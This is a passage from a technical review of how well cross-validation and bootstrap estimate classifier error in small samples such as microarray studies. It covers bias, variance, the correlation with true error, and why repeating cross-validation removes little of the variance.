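Dougherty (2001) warned in *Small sample issues for microarray-based classification* that an unbiased estimate with a large variance will often be much too low, and that gene selection makes this a serious problem. A researcher choosing up to 20 of 200 genes for a classifier has more than 10^27 possible gene sets. If the two groups of patients are even moderately different, thousands of these sets may have an estimated error of zero. Most of those estimates will be too low by chance, and the researcher cannot tell which.

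Dougherty also considered theoretical bounds on the error of these estimates. For a classifier that labels each new case by its k nearest neighbours, the mean squared difference between the leave-one-out estimate and the true error is at most (6k + 1)/n. With one neighbour and 175 cases, the standard deviation of that difference is therefore at most 20 percentage points. Dougherty acknowledges that it may be much smaller, but the bound was too loose to be useful to researchers with 30 or 50 arrays. With a separate test set, 25 test cases are enough to keep the standard deviation at or below 10 points, but a study with 30 arrays would then have only five left for training.

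Braga-Neto and Dougherty (2004), in *Is cross-validation valid for small-sample microarray classification?*, then measured the errors directly. Their simulation compared cross-validation, the training error and the bootstrap for three learners:

- linear discriminant analysis;
- the 3-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a case the majority label of the three most similar training cases;
- CART, a method for building decision trees.

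They used both artificial data and real data from breast-cancer patients. They drew a small sample, trained a classifier on it, estimated the classifier's error from the same sample, and compared the estimate with the true error. Repeating this many times produced what they called the deviation distribution, the distribution of the estimate minus the true error. Its mean is the bias, and its variance shows how precise the estimator is. They also recorded the root-mean-square error, the quartiles and the outliers. The outliers matter because a researcher with one dataset gets only one draw from this distribution, which could be an outlier.

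Cross-validation was much less biased than the training error, but Braga-Neto and Dougherty judged its variance too high and concluded that individual estimates are unreliable for small samples. Bootstrap estimates varied less but took much more computing. They were often more biased than cross-validation, though far less biased than the training error. Most microarray papers at the time reported a cross-validated error from a small sample, so the conclusion applied to much of the published literature.

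Dougherty and Dalton (2013), in *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification*, describe a later example with 295 breast-cancer patients in two prognosis groups of 115 and 180. The researchers started with the 2,000 genes that varied most, narrowed them to ten with a t test, and trained a linear discriminant classifier on 50 randomly chosen patients. They estimated its error by leave-one-out and then tested it on the other 245 patients. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimates varied widely, and their correlation with the error on the other patients was close to zero and slightly negative.

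A cross-validation estimate can still be informative. Every sample in the experiment came from the same 295 patients, so the true errors were probably fairly similar, which left little variation for the estimates to predict. A researcher who knows nothing about the population still learns something from an estimate of 20% rather than 45%.

The study's design may also explain part of the negative correlation. If some patients were hard for every classifier and the sample of 50 included more than its share of them, the remaining 245 would include fewer. Each extra percentage point of error in the sample would then go with about a fifth of a point (50/245) less error among the rest. The stronger findings are that the estimates varied so much and that, within one population, they barely distinguished the better classifiers from the worse ones.

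### The objection about gene selection

In *Prediction error estimation*, Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer (2005) objected that Braga-Neto and Dougherty had left gene selection out of the resampling, and considered their conclusions inappropriate for data with thousands of measurements. In real microarray studies, choosing the genes is part of the learner, so leaving out that step makes the problem simpler than the one researchers face.

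Their own comparison included gene selection. They tested several learning algorithms on simulated data with a strong signal, microarray data with an intermediate one and protein measurements with a weak one. In small samples, the training error and the estimate from a single split into training and test cases were seriously biased. Leave-one-out, 5-fold and 10-fold cross-validation and the .632+ bootstrap had the lowest mean squared errors, but the .632+ bootstrap was quite biased when the sample was small and the signal strong. The differences in performance between the methods shrank as the number of patients grew.

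These results support choosing cross-validation from among the available methods, but they don't show that its estimates are accurate. The lowest mean squared error in a comparison can still be large, and Molinaro and colleagues reported large standard deviations for their estimators. Their work weakened the case for replacing cross-validation with the bootstrap, but it gave researchers with 50 patients little reason to trust a single estimate.

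Including gene selection may make matters worse. Xiao, Hua and Dougherty (2007), in *Quantification of the Impact of Feature Selection on the Variance of Cross-Validation*, compared the variance of the deviation distribution with and without gene selection, using three artificial populations and data from a breast-cancer study. The distribution was significantly more spread out when the learner had to select its own genes. A plausible reason is that small samples often lead to different gene sets, so the classifiers differ more from one another. Molinaro and colleagues were right about how to run the experiment, but these results suggest that the original experiment understated the problem.

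### Does the experiment aim at the wrong error?

Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues (2012) raised a second objection in *Estimating misclassification error*. They argued that simulations like these overstate the variance because they compare each estimate with the true error of the classifier trained on all the cases. Cross-validation tests the fold classifiers, which have true errors of their own, so some of the measured deviation comes from this mismatch. Ounpraseuth and colleagues thought it more logical to compare the error rate in each fold with the true error of the classifier tested on that fold. They advised against estimating the true error of one trained classifier, and recommended cross-validation for judging how well a learner predicts future cases.

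The researchers did not run the fold-by-fold comparison, which they feared might take too much computing, but their simulations show how large the deviations are under the usual definition. They generated populations of 10,000 cases in two classes with normally distributed measurements, and drew 1,000 samples from each population at each sample size. They trained a classifier on each sample using quadratic discriminant analysis, which allows a curved boundary between the classes, and tested it on the cases outside the sample to find its true error. They also ran the experiment on the 295 breast-cancer patients, drawing samples of 50 and testing on the remaining 245.

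The table shows the standard deviation of the difference between the estimated and true error, in percentage points. In the artificial data, the class averages are one standard deviation apart. The last column shows the binomial formula's result for a fixed classifier with the same average error, tested on the same number of independent cases.

| Data | Cases | Average true error | Leave-one-out | 10-fold, many runs | Binomial |
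|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement | 50 | 31% | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| One measurement | 100 | 30% | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Five measurements | 50 | 38% | 8.3 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Five measurements | 100 | 35% | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Breast-cancer patients, five genes | 50 | 24% | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The 10-fold estimates are averages over 250 runs with 50 cases and 500 runs with 100 cases, far more runs than people normally use. Even so, they vary only slightly less than the leave-one-out estimates.

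The binomial column suggests how much the objection could matter. Comparing each fold with its own classifier would remove the differences between classifiers, but not the chance variation from having only 50 or 100 test cases. With one measurement, the observed spread is about as large as the binomial value, so the change would remove almost nothing. With five measurements and 50 cases it could remove more, since leave-one-out has a spread of 8.3 points against a binomial value of 6.9. Even if the whole difference came from the mismatch that Ounpraseuth and colleagues describe, a standard deviation of about 7 points would remain.

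The breast-cancer figures are somewhat inflated for a different reason. The test set has only 245 patients, which adds a standard deviation of about 2.7 points to the measured true error. Correcting for this would lower the leave-one-out figure from 7.5 to about 7. The objection by Molinaro and colleagues also applies, because the researchers chose the five genes before drawing the samples. A learner that had to select the genes itself would probably have done worse.

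Ounpraseuth and colleagues are right that cross-validation is a poor guide to the true error of one particular classifier, as Braga-Neto and Dougherty had found. But a hospital about to use the classifier needs to know that error. Ounpraseuth and colleagues advise researchers to estimate the learner's expected error instead. This makes the claim more modest but does little to make the estimate more accurate, because most of the error in the table comes from the small number of test cases. They also accept that estimates can vary a great deal when a small dataset has many measurements per case.

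They mainly wanted to test another attempt to lower the variance, bootstrap cross-validation, which Fu, Carroll and Wang had proposed for small samples in 2005. The method draws a bootstrap sample and then runs leave-one-out on it. Because a bootstrap sample contains duplicates, a copy of the held-out patient is often still in the training set. The estimates varied less but were too low. With five measurements and 50 cases, the average estimate was 27%, while the average true error was 38%. The root-mean-square error of the estimates was about 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for ordinary leave-one-out. On the breast-cancer data, the average estimate was 17% and the true error was 24%.

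### What was left of the criticism

None of the replies showed that a single cross-validated estimate from a few dozen cases is precise. The research did undermine the idea that the bootstrap is a general solution, since its lower variance can come with substantial bias. *Cross-validation and bootstrapping are unreliable in small sample classification* (Isaksson, Wallman and colleagues, 2008) extended the criticism to both methods. Varoquaux later found errors of similar size in simulations of brain imaging, another field where samples are small.

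The advice to repeat cross-validation also persisted. Ounpraseuth and colleagues recommended 10 to 30 repetitions to account for the variation, and treated the variance between runs as a measure of how reproducible an estimate is. In their five-measurement simulation with 50 cases, the standard deviation between runs on the same dataset was about 3.5 points, less than half the 7.6 points that remained between the averaged estimate and the true error. A researcher who looked only at how well the runs agreed would therefore have thought the estimate much more precise than it was.

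## How do the spreads over folds, runs and datasets differ from the spread of the true error?

The standard deviations of the error estimate over folds, over runs and over datasets, and the standard deviation of the true error, are easy to confuse. For the same learner and sample size, one of them can be more than ten times another.

### Four standard deviations

The **fold spread** is the standard deviation of the error rates of the K folds in one run, so it measures how much the error rate varies between small groups of cases. In the example with 20 patients, the five folds had error rates of 25%, 0%, 50%, 25% and 25%, which gives a fold spread of about 18 percentage points. It is this large mainly because each fold has only four patients, so one extra mistake changes a fold's error rate by 25 points.

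The **run spread** is the standard deviation of the estimate over many runs on the same dataset, each with a new random partition. It measures how much the estimate depends on the choice of partition. Leave-one-out normally has no run spread.

The **estimate spread** is the standard deviation of the cross-validation estimate over many datasets of the same size from the same population. It measures how much the estimate might have differed if the study had recruited other patients. For a single run, it also includes the effect of the partition, because the variance of the estimate is exactly the sum of the sampling variance and the split noise, as O'Connell and Speiser prove.

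The **true-error spread** is the standard deviation of the true error over those same datasets. It arises because different training sets produce different classifiers, some better than others, and it would exist even if nobody estimated the error.

A researcher with one dataset can compute the fold spread and the run spread. Measuring the estimate spread takes many datasets, and measuring the true-error spread also takes many test cases. Someone with that much data for a real problem would have little need for cross-validation. Methodologists measure these two spreads by simulating data or by drawing many small samples from one large dataset, as Flint and colleagues did with brain scans.

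The four spreads can differ widely, even for a rule that is fixed in advance and needs no training. Suppose the rule mislabels 30% of the population and an analyst runs 10-fold cross-validation on it with 50 cases. The partition doesn't affect which cases the rule gets wrong, so every run gives the same total and the spread over runs is zero. The spread of the true error is also zero, because the rule is the same for every dataset. The spread of the estimate over datasets is the binomial value, √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points, and the spread over folds is about 20 points. Ten runs would all give the same estimate, which could easily be 6 points off.

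Real learners change with their training data, so their run spread is above zero. The table compares the spreads in simulations by Ounpraseuth and colleagues, who used quadratic discriminant analysis and 10-fold cross-validation. The fold spread comes from the binomial formula, and the last column repeats the standard deviations given earlier for the difference between the averaged estimate and the true error. All figures are in percentage points.

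| Data | Cases | Fold spread (calculated) | Run spread | Estimate minus true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement | 50 | 21 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| One measurement | 100 | 15 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Five measurements | 50 | 22 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Five measurements | 100 | 15 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Breast-cancer patients, five genes | 50 | 19 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

The fold spread overstates the likely error of the estimate by a factor of about three, and the run spread understates it by a factor of two to five. Dividing the fold spread by √10, to allow for averaging over ten folds, happens to work well for these data, but Bates and colleagues found that confidence intervals built on similar reasoning can be much too narrow.

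The run spread is larger with five measurements than with one, probably because the classifier is less stable. With five measurements, quadratic discriminant analysis estimates 20 numbers per class from about two dozen cases, so swapping a few training cases can noticeably move the boundary.

### How the spreads combine

The error that matters to someone about to use a classifier is the difference between the estimate and that classifier's true error. Both numbers vary from dataset to dataset. The average of their squared difference is

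mean squared deviation = bias² + variance of the estimate + variance of the true error − 2 × covariance.

This follows from two standard facts. A quantity's mean square is its squared mean plus its variance, and the mean difference between the estimate and the true error is the bias. The variance of that difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The covariance is the correlation between the estimate and the true error multiplied by their spreads.

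Suppose that with 50 cases the bias is 1 point, the estimate spread is 8 points and the true-error spread is 4 points. These figures are invented, but their sizes are realistic. The first three terms are 1 + 64 + 16 = 81, and the result depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | 2 × covariance | Mean squared deviation | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81 | 9.0 points |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 68.2 | 8.3 points |
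| 0.8 | 51.2 | 29.8 | 5.5 points |

When the correlation is high, datasets that give a poor classifier also tend to give a high estimate, so much of the variation cancels. With zero correlation nothing cancels, and the differences between classifiers add to the estimate's error. Even a perfect correlation would leave a deviation of 4.1 points, because the estimates would still vary twice as much as the true errors.

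If the target is the expected error, a fixed number, the last two terms of the formula disappear. In the example the mean squared deviation is then 1 + 64 = 65, and its square root is 8.1 points. The estimate is therefore closer to the true error than to the expected error only if the correlation is greater than half the ratio of the true-error spread to the estimate spread, which is 0.25 here.

Yousef (2019), in *A Leisurely Look at Versions and Variants of the Cross Validation Estimator*, measured all these terms in a simulation, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of the error rate. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random case from one class higher than a random case from the other, so guessing gives 50%. Yousef generated 1,000 training sets at each sample size, with five normally distributed measurements per case, and found each classifier's true AUC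 by testing it on 1,000 new cases per class. Spreads and deviations below are in percentage points of AUC.

| Cases | Spread of true AUC | Spread of estimate | Correlation | Deviation from the classifier's AUC | Deviation from the average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 0.26 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 0.35 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 0.34 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.23 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

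The deviations are root-mean-square values. With 20 cases, the estimates were 2.7 points too low on average, and the formula gives 7.1 + 89.7 + 18.8 − 21.0 = 94.6, whose square root is 9.7. The correlations were just high enough to make the estimate closer to the individual classifier's AUC than to the average AUC, but always by less than 0.4 points. Yousef therefore treats the estimates as practically equally accurate for both targets and describes all the resampling methods as estimating the average. A plot of the same experiment labels the estimates as bootstrap-based, so the cross-validation figures may differ slightly.

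The correlation also determines how much a researcher can learn by comparing two datasets. If the estimate from one dataset is a point higher than from another, the true value will be higher by, on average,

correlation × (true spread / estimate spread).

In Yousef's simulation with 50 cases, a difference in estimated AUC corresponds on average to a true difference about 0.15 times as large (0.35 × 2.7/6.5). If two laboratories train the same learner on samples from the same population, and one reports an AUC 10 points higher, its classifier is probably only about 1.5 points better.

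### Why the correlation vanishes in linear regression

Bates and colleagues proved that, for linear regression by ordinary least squares, the cross-validated estimate is uncorrelated with the model's true error once the inputs are fixed. Ordinary least squares is a common method that predicts a numerical outcome, rather than a category, from each case's inputs. It chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors on the training cases. The theorem assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise with the same variance for every case. The true error is the model's average squared prediction error on new cases.

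The proof holds the inputs fixed, so only the noise in the outcomes varies from dataset to dataset. It has four steps:

1. The true error depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients. A new case's average squared error is the variance of the noise plus the average squared gap between the fitted model's prediction and the true linear function. The noise variance and the true function belong to the population, so the fitted coefficients are the only part that changes with the training data.

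2. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, which are the differences between the outcomes and the predictions of the model trained on all the cases. To see why, suppose someone adds 3 × age to every outcome, where age is one of the inputs. The least-squares model from any set of training folds then changes by exactly 3 × age. Its predictions for the held-out cases shift by the same amount as their outcomes, so the held-out errors do not change. The same is true of any other linear function of the inputs, a property that Bates and colleagues call linear invariance. Now subtract the full model's predictions from the outcomes. This turns the outcomes into the residuals but leaves the estimate unchanged, so the residuals and the inputs are enough to compute it.

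3. The fitted coefficients and the residuals are independent. Least squares divides the noise into a part that a linear function of the inputs can reproduce and a part that it can't. The reproducible part shifts the coefficients, and the remainder makes up the residuals. These parts are perpendicular to each other, and perpendicular parts of normal noise with equal variance are independent.

4. The estimate is a function of the residuals and the true error is a function of the coefficients, so the two are also independent.

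Noise that pushes the coefficients away from their true values does not show up in the residuals, because the fitted model absorbs it. An unlucky training set therefore produces a worse model, but the model's cross-validation estimate is no higher than usual.

The argument doesn't depend on the number of folds, so it also applies to leave-one-out and to averages over many runs. Bates and colleagues show that the bootstrap, a single hold-out set and Mallows's Cp, a formula that adds a penalty to the training error, all give estimates with the same property. Switching to one of these methods therefore won't produce an estimate that moves with the true error.

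In practice the inputs also differ between datasets. Unusual inputs could raise both the estimate and the true error, which would create some correlation between them. Bates and colleagues analysed this for datasets in which the number of cases, n, and the number of input variables grow in proportion. The variance in the true error due to noise shrinks like 1/n, while the variance due to the inputs shrinks like 1/n², so the overall correlation tends to zero. If the number of input variables stays fixed while n grows, the true error and the expected error become so close, relative to the precision of the estimate, that it hardly matters which one is the target.

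They tested the result on datasets of 100 cases with 20 independent, normally distributed inputs, generating 2,000 sets of outcomes for each fixed set of inputs. As the theorem predicts, the estimate had a larger mean squared error when they compared it with the true error than when they compared it with the average true error for those inputs. Comparing it with the expected error gave almost the same result as comparing it with that average.

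If the noise has a variance of 1, as in the paper's other regression simulations, standard formulas give an expected error of about 1.25 and a true-error spread of about 0.09. Differences in the inputs alone would produce a spread of only about 0.01. The variance of the true error therefore adds about 0.008 to the mean squared error, which lies roughly between 0.045 and 0.06 in the plots by Bates and colleagues. Changing the target from the true error to the expected error would lower the mean squared error by about 15%. Most of the rest comes from the spread of the estimate, which affects both targets equally.

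### How far this applies to classifiers

The proof relies on features of least squares that classifiers lack. A classifier's error is a count of wrong labels, and its training does not split the noise into independent coefficients and residuals. No equivalent theorem exists for classifiers, so the evidence for them comes from simulations.

Bates and colleagues simulated logistic regression, a classification method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. They varied the numbers of cases and inputs while keeping the error of the best possible classifier at 22.5%. The correlation between the cross-validated estimate and the true error was small, although larger than for least squares, and the estimate was slightly closer to the expected error than to the true error. In a separate experiment with regularization, which keeps the coefficients from becoming extreme, the estimate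 rose and fell with the true error, but only weakly.

Classifiers for gene data have far more measurements than cases to learn from. Xiao and colleagues found that error estimates deviate more from the true error when the learner has to select its own genes. In *Decorrelation of the True and Estimated Classifier Errors in High-Dimensional Settings*, Hanczar, Hua and Dougherty (2007) asked whether this happens because the estimated and true errors become less correlated.

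They generated data from two equally common classes with normally distributed measurements, using 15 combinations of population, learner and sample size. Samples had 50 or 100 cases, and each case had 200 or 400 measurements. For each sample they trained a classifier, found its true error on 10,000 new cases, and estimated the error by leave-one-out, by five runs of 5-fold cross-validation and by the .632 bootstrap. They did this 10,000 times for each setting, under three conditions:

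- the learner received a small set of measurements that nobody had used the data to choose;
- the learner used all the measurements;
- the learner selected a small set itself, with the selection repeated inside cross-validation.

In one typical setting, the learner was the 3-nearest-neighbour rule, with 100 cases and either 10 or 400 measurements. The correlations between estimate and true error were as follows:

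| Estimator | 10 measurements given | All 400 used | 10 selected from 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 5-fold, five runs | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| .632 bootstrap | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

When the learner selected its own measurements, its true error averaged 26% and the 5-fold estimate averaged 27%. The estimates were nearly unbiased, but a higher estimate gave almost no indication that the classifier was worse.

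Over all 15 combinations, the median correlation for 5-fold cross-validation was 0.61 with a given set of measurements and 0.18 when a t test selected them. With selection, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.40, and only one combination, quadratic discriminant analysis with 50 cases, had a higher correlation than without selection. Using every measurement gave correlations between 0.11 and 0.56, so a large number of candidate measurements can reduce the correlation even without selection.

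The high correlations in the first condition may reflect differences between the simulated populations. The simulation drew the differences between the class averages at random, but it is unclear from the paper whether it did so once or again for each repetition. If it drew new ones each time, some of the 10,000 populations were easier to classify than others, and both the estimate and the true error would have been lower for the easy ones. That would create a correlation even if the estimate did not track how good or bad a particular training set happened to be. The effect would be strongest with ten given measurements, because selecting the best ten of 400 evens out the differences between populations. Yousef's much lower correlations, with five given measurements, are consistent with this explanation.

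Hanczar and colleagues concluded that lost correlation matters more than a change in the spreads. In their formula, the amount the true error changes with the estimate is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, and selection reduced the correlation by a larger factor than the ratio in every combination they plotted. The lost correlation explains why the estimate is a poor guide to which classifiers are better. It explains less about the size of the deviations, because the covariance can't remove much error when the true-error spread is small. In the invented example above, if the true-error spread were 1 point instead of 4, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 would lower the typical deviation only from 8.1 to 7.3 points.

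The researchers also used real gene data from the 295 breast-cancer patients in the studies described earlier and from 203 lung tumours. They trained on 50 cases at a time and measured the true error on the rest. With gene selection, the correlations for 5-fold cross-validation ranged from 0.05 to 0.24 for the breast data and from −0.09 to 0.39 for the lung data. Drawing every sample from a small pool lowers these correlations, as in the later experiment by Dougherty and Dalton. The synthetic data don't have this problem because the test cases are new.

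The correlation between the estimated and true error rose slowly with sample size. When a linear support vector machine used the five of 200 measurements that a t test ranked highest, the correlation was 0.08 with 50 cases, 0.23 with 200 and 0.43 with 2,000. A low correlation does little harm with 2,000 cases, because both the estimate and the true error then vary very little between datasets.

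## Why does repeating cross-validation leave most of the variance in place?

Every run of repeated cross-validation uses the same cases. If the sample happens to contain unusually many easy ones, all the runs will be too optimistic, and averaging them won't correct that. Repetition is still the usual advice. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation (2017)* recommends it for small samples to reduce the variance that comes from the random partition. The same paper points out that the predictions for one case in different runs are correlated, since a learner tends to get easy cases right every time and outliers wrong every time. This correlation limits how much repetition can reduce the variance.

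### Splitting the variance in two

Suppose an analyst runs K-fold cross-validation R times on one dataset, drawing each partition independently at random. The variance of the average of the R error estimates follows in four steps.

1. For any dataset, imagine running cross-validation on every possible partition and averaging the results. Call this the dataset's long-run average. It is a fixed number for a given dataset, and it is the value that the average of R runs approaches as R grows.
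2. The average of R runs therefore equals the long-run average plus a remainder that depends on which R partitions came up. The remainder averages zero for every dataset, so it is uncorrelated with the long-run average, and the variances of the two parts simply add.
3. The long-run average varies from one dataset to another. Its variance is the sampling variance, and R does not appear in it.
4. Once the dataset is fixed, the R runs are independent draws from the same distribution, so the variance of their average is the variance of a single run divided by R. Averaging over datasets gives the split noise divided by R.

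The result is

variance of the average of R runs = sampling variance + split noise / R.

This formula applies the law of total variance, which splits the variance of any quantity into the variance of its conditional average and the average of its conditional variance. O'Connell and Speiser show that the formula holds exactly at every sample size if the cases are independent draws from one population, the partitions don't depend on the data, and the learner ignores the order of its training cases. It assumes nothing else about the learner or the distribution except a finite variance.

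The familiar rule that averaging R measurements divides the variance by R assumes that the measurements are independent. Two runs on the same dataset are independent only once the dataset is fixed. Across datasets, their covariance equals the sampling variance, so their correlation is

ρ = sampling variance / (sampling variance + split noise).

Averaging R runs multiplies the variance of a single run by ρ + (1 − ρ)/R, which never falls below ρ. If ρ is 0.9, ten runs cut the variance by 9%, and a million runs cut it by 10%. Unlimited runs on one dataset would then reduce the variance about as much as averaging single runs on 1/0.9, or 1.1, independent datasets.

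The formula also applies to the difference between the estimate and the final classifier's true error, which is what matters to someone about to use that classifier. The true error does not depend on the partition, so the average squared difference is a part that does not depend on R plus the split noise divided by R. In the simulations of Ounpraseuth and colleagues with five measurements and 50 cases, the difference had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points after 250 runs, and the run spread was 3.5 points. The difference after a single run must therefore have had a standard deviation of about √(7.6² + 3.5²), or 8.4 points, and ten runs would have reduced it to 7.7. Across their five settings, repetition could remove between about 4% and 17% of the variance.

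Vanwinckelen (2017), in the doctoral thesis *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*, calls the variance over partitions of one dataset "internal variance" and suggests that people misunderstand the variance of cross-validation because several random factors affect the estimate. A third factor appears when the learner uses random numbers, as neural networks and random forests do. If each run uses fresh random numbers, their effect adds to the split noise, and averaging over R repetitions divides that variance by R too. Eve and colleagues describe a kind of repetition that takes less computation, in which the analyst keeps one split and retrains with new random numbers. This averages out only the part of the error that changes from one training run to the next. If the learner uses no random numbers, retraining produces the same classifier, so it doesn't reduce the variance.

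### A classifier that never changes

The simplest case is a learner that always returns the same classifier, chosen before anyone sees the data, which mislabels a share p of the population. As in the earlier example of a fixed rule, the classifier makes the same mistakes under every partition, so the learner's split noise is zero.

For a constant learner with error rate p, the entire variance of the cross-validated estimate is the binomial sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, whether the analyst runs cross-validation once or a thousand times. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, use this learner as a baseline for judging cross-validation and note that the number of folds makes no difference either. In the worst case, p = 50%, the variance is 1/(4n), which gives a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points with 50 cases and 5 points with 100.

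The partition cannot change anything in this example, so the example isolates the main source of error in small samples, which is that 50 cases are too few to measure an error rate precisely. More runs would test the same 50 cases again. When a learner responds to its training data, the choice of split adds some noise, and the next example shows how much in a case where all the terms can be calculated.

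### Predicting with the training mean

Suppose a learner for predicting a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, always predicts the average outcome of its training cases, whatever the patient's other measurements. The error of a prediction is the squared difference between the predicted and actual values. The outcomes are normally distributed with variance σ².

With n cases in K equal folds, let Ȳ be the average of all the outcomes and Ȳₖ the average in fold k. When fold k is held out, the learner predicts the average of the other folds, which is (KȲ − Ȳₖ)/(K − 1). Subtracting this from the fold's own average gives

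Ȳₖ − prediction = K/(K − 1) × (Ȳₖ − Ȳ).

The held-out fold's average is thus further from the prediction than from the overall average, because the prediction is calculated without the cases that pulled the overall average towards the fold.

The squared errors in a fold add up to the squared deviations of its cases from Ȳₖ, plus n/K times the squared gap between Ȳₖ and the prediction. Summing over the folds gives the cross-validation estimate:

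estimate = (1/n) × [W + (K/(K − 1))² × B].

W is the within-fold sum of squares, the total of the squared deviations of the outcomes from their own fold's average. B is the between-fold sum of squares, n/K times the sum of the squared differences between Ȳₖ and Ȳ. Their sum, T = W + B, is the total of the squared deviations from Ȳ. It does not depend on the partition. With five folds, (K/(K − 1))² is 25/16, so the estimate can also be written as

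estimate = (1/n) × [T + (9/16) × B].

Only B changes when the analyst reshuffles, and B is a small part of T. With 50 cases, B averages 4/49 of T, or about 8%.

For normal data, W/σ² and B/σ² are independent and follow chi-squared distributions with n − K and K − 1 degrees of freedom. The variance of a chi-squared distribution is twice its degrees of freedom, so with n = 50 and K = 5 the variance of a single run is

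(2σ⁴/50²) × [45 + 4 × (25/16)²] = 0.0438σ⁴.

To find the variance after endless repetition, replace B with its average over all partitions, which is 4T/49. The estimate becomes (T/50) × (1 + 9/16 × 4/49), or 1.0459 × T/50. T/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with 49 degrees of freedom, so the variance is

1.0459² × 2 × 49σ⁴/50² = 0.0429σ⁴.

The difference, 0.0009σ⁴, is the split noise. Repeating cross-validation indefinitely removes all of it, but it makes up only 2.1% of the estimate's variance. If the standard deviation of blood pressure is 10 units, σ² is 100, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 20.9 to 20.7 squared units. The estimate averages 102.5 in both cases. One more patient would have reduced the variance about as much as an unlimited number of runs, since the variance is roughly 2σ⁴/n.

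The same calculation with five folds and other sample sizes gives:

| Cases | Standard deviation, one run | Standard deviation, endless runs | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.352σ² | 0.345σ² | 4.0% |
| 50 | 0.209σ² | 0.207σ² | 2.1% |
| 200 | 0.1012σ² | 0.1009σ² | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0448σ² | 0.0448σ² | 0.1% |

Repetition removes the largest share in small samples, but it is still a small share.

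### Why reshuffling changes so little

Split noise is also often small for learners more complicated than the training mean, and the theory of O'Connell and Speiser explains why.

Each run of K-fold cross-validation tests every case once and trains on it K − 1 times, so an unusual case has the same weight in every run. If the estimate were simply a sum of separate contributions from individual cases, every run would give the same estimate and the split noise would be zero.

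Reshuffling changes which cases share a fold. A case helps train the classifier tested on another case only if the two are in different folds. The split noise therefore comes only from the joint effects of two or more cases. For a learner whose predictions depend a little on many training cases, the variance from these joint effects shrinks like 1/n², while the variance from the cases' separate contributions shrinks like 1/n. In the training-mean example, the separate contributions are nearly all of T, and the folds matter only through B.

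Burman (1989), in *A comparative study of ordinary cross-validation*, had already reached this result for large samples. Burman studied a version of the estimate with a correction for the smaller training sets, and approximated the variance of its difference from the true error as

γ₀/n + [1 + 1/(R(K − 1))] × γ₁/n² + 2γ₂/n².

The constants γ₀, γ₁ and γ₂ depend on the learner and the population. The number of runs appears only in a term divided by n², so repetition doesn't change the leading term, γ₀/n. When the learner fits a straight line by least squares and the true relationship is a straight line with normal noise, γ₀ is 2σ⁴, γ₁ is 16σ⁴ and γ₂ is zero. With 50 cases and five folds, the formula then gives a variance of 0.0480σ⁴ for one run and 0.0464σ⁴ for infinitely many, a reduction of about 3%. Burman also simulated fitting a line to a curved relationship with only 12 or 24 cases. The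 variance over partitions was again quite small compared with the variance of the estimate around the true error.

O'Connell and Speiser measured the total variance on 100,000 simulated datasets and the split noise on 6,000 datasets with 30 partitions each. Their learner predicted each outcome as a weighted average of the training outcomes, with more weight on nearby cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, it predicted a probability, and the error was the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. With five folds, split noise made up 2.5% of the variance of a single run at 250 cases, 1.3% at 500 and 0.6% at 1,000. With ten folds, the shares were 1.0%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The shares roughly halve with each doubling of the sample, as the 1/n² rule predicts.

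A smaller experiment used 25 cases and five folds. For the training mean, the split noise of one run was 3.7% of the sampling variance, matching the formula for normal data even though these outcomes weren't normal. For a learner that predicts the outcome of the single nearest training case, the split noise was about 17% of the sampling variance, or 14% of the total variance.

The nearest-neighbour learner is very sensitive to which pairs of cases share a fold, because a prediction can change completely if the nearest case is in the same fold as the case being tested. O'Connell and Speiser prove that for this learner the joint effects do not shrink relative to the rest of the variance as the sample grows. Repetition removes more of the variance with such learners, and with Monte Carlo cross-validation, where some cases are tested more often than others. But even in the nearest-neighbour experiment,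 six-sevenths of the variance would remain after unlimited repetition.

### Narrower intervals around the wrong number

When an analyst repeats cross-validation, the average usually stabilizes, and the analyst may take this as a sign of accuracy. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel tested whether the average stabilizes near the right value.

They took nine datasets of 3,196 to 48,842 cases from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning datasets. They treated each dataset as a complete population and drew a random sample of 200 or 1,000 cases from it. On each sample they trained the two learners from Kohavi's study, C4.5 decision trees and naive Bayes. They then estimated each classifier's accuracy with one, 10 and 30 runs of ten-fold cross-validation and put a 95% confidence interval around each estimate. Finally, they checked each interval against the classifier's accuracy on the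 cases left out of the sample.

The widths of their intervals match the binomial formula with R × n test cases, where R is the number of runs and n is the number of cases. This treats ten runs on 200 cases as 2,000 independent tests, and 30 runs as 6,000, as if each run had tested 200 new patients.

Two results with samples of 200 cases show what happened. The first uses census records, and the second uses positions from a chess endgame.

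| Learner and data | 1 run | 10 runs | 30 runs | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, census records | 72.0% (65.8–78.2%) | 71.9% (69.9–73.8%) | 72.1% (71.0–73.3%) | 76.1% |
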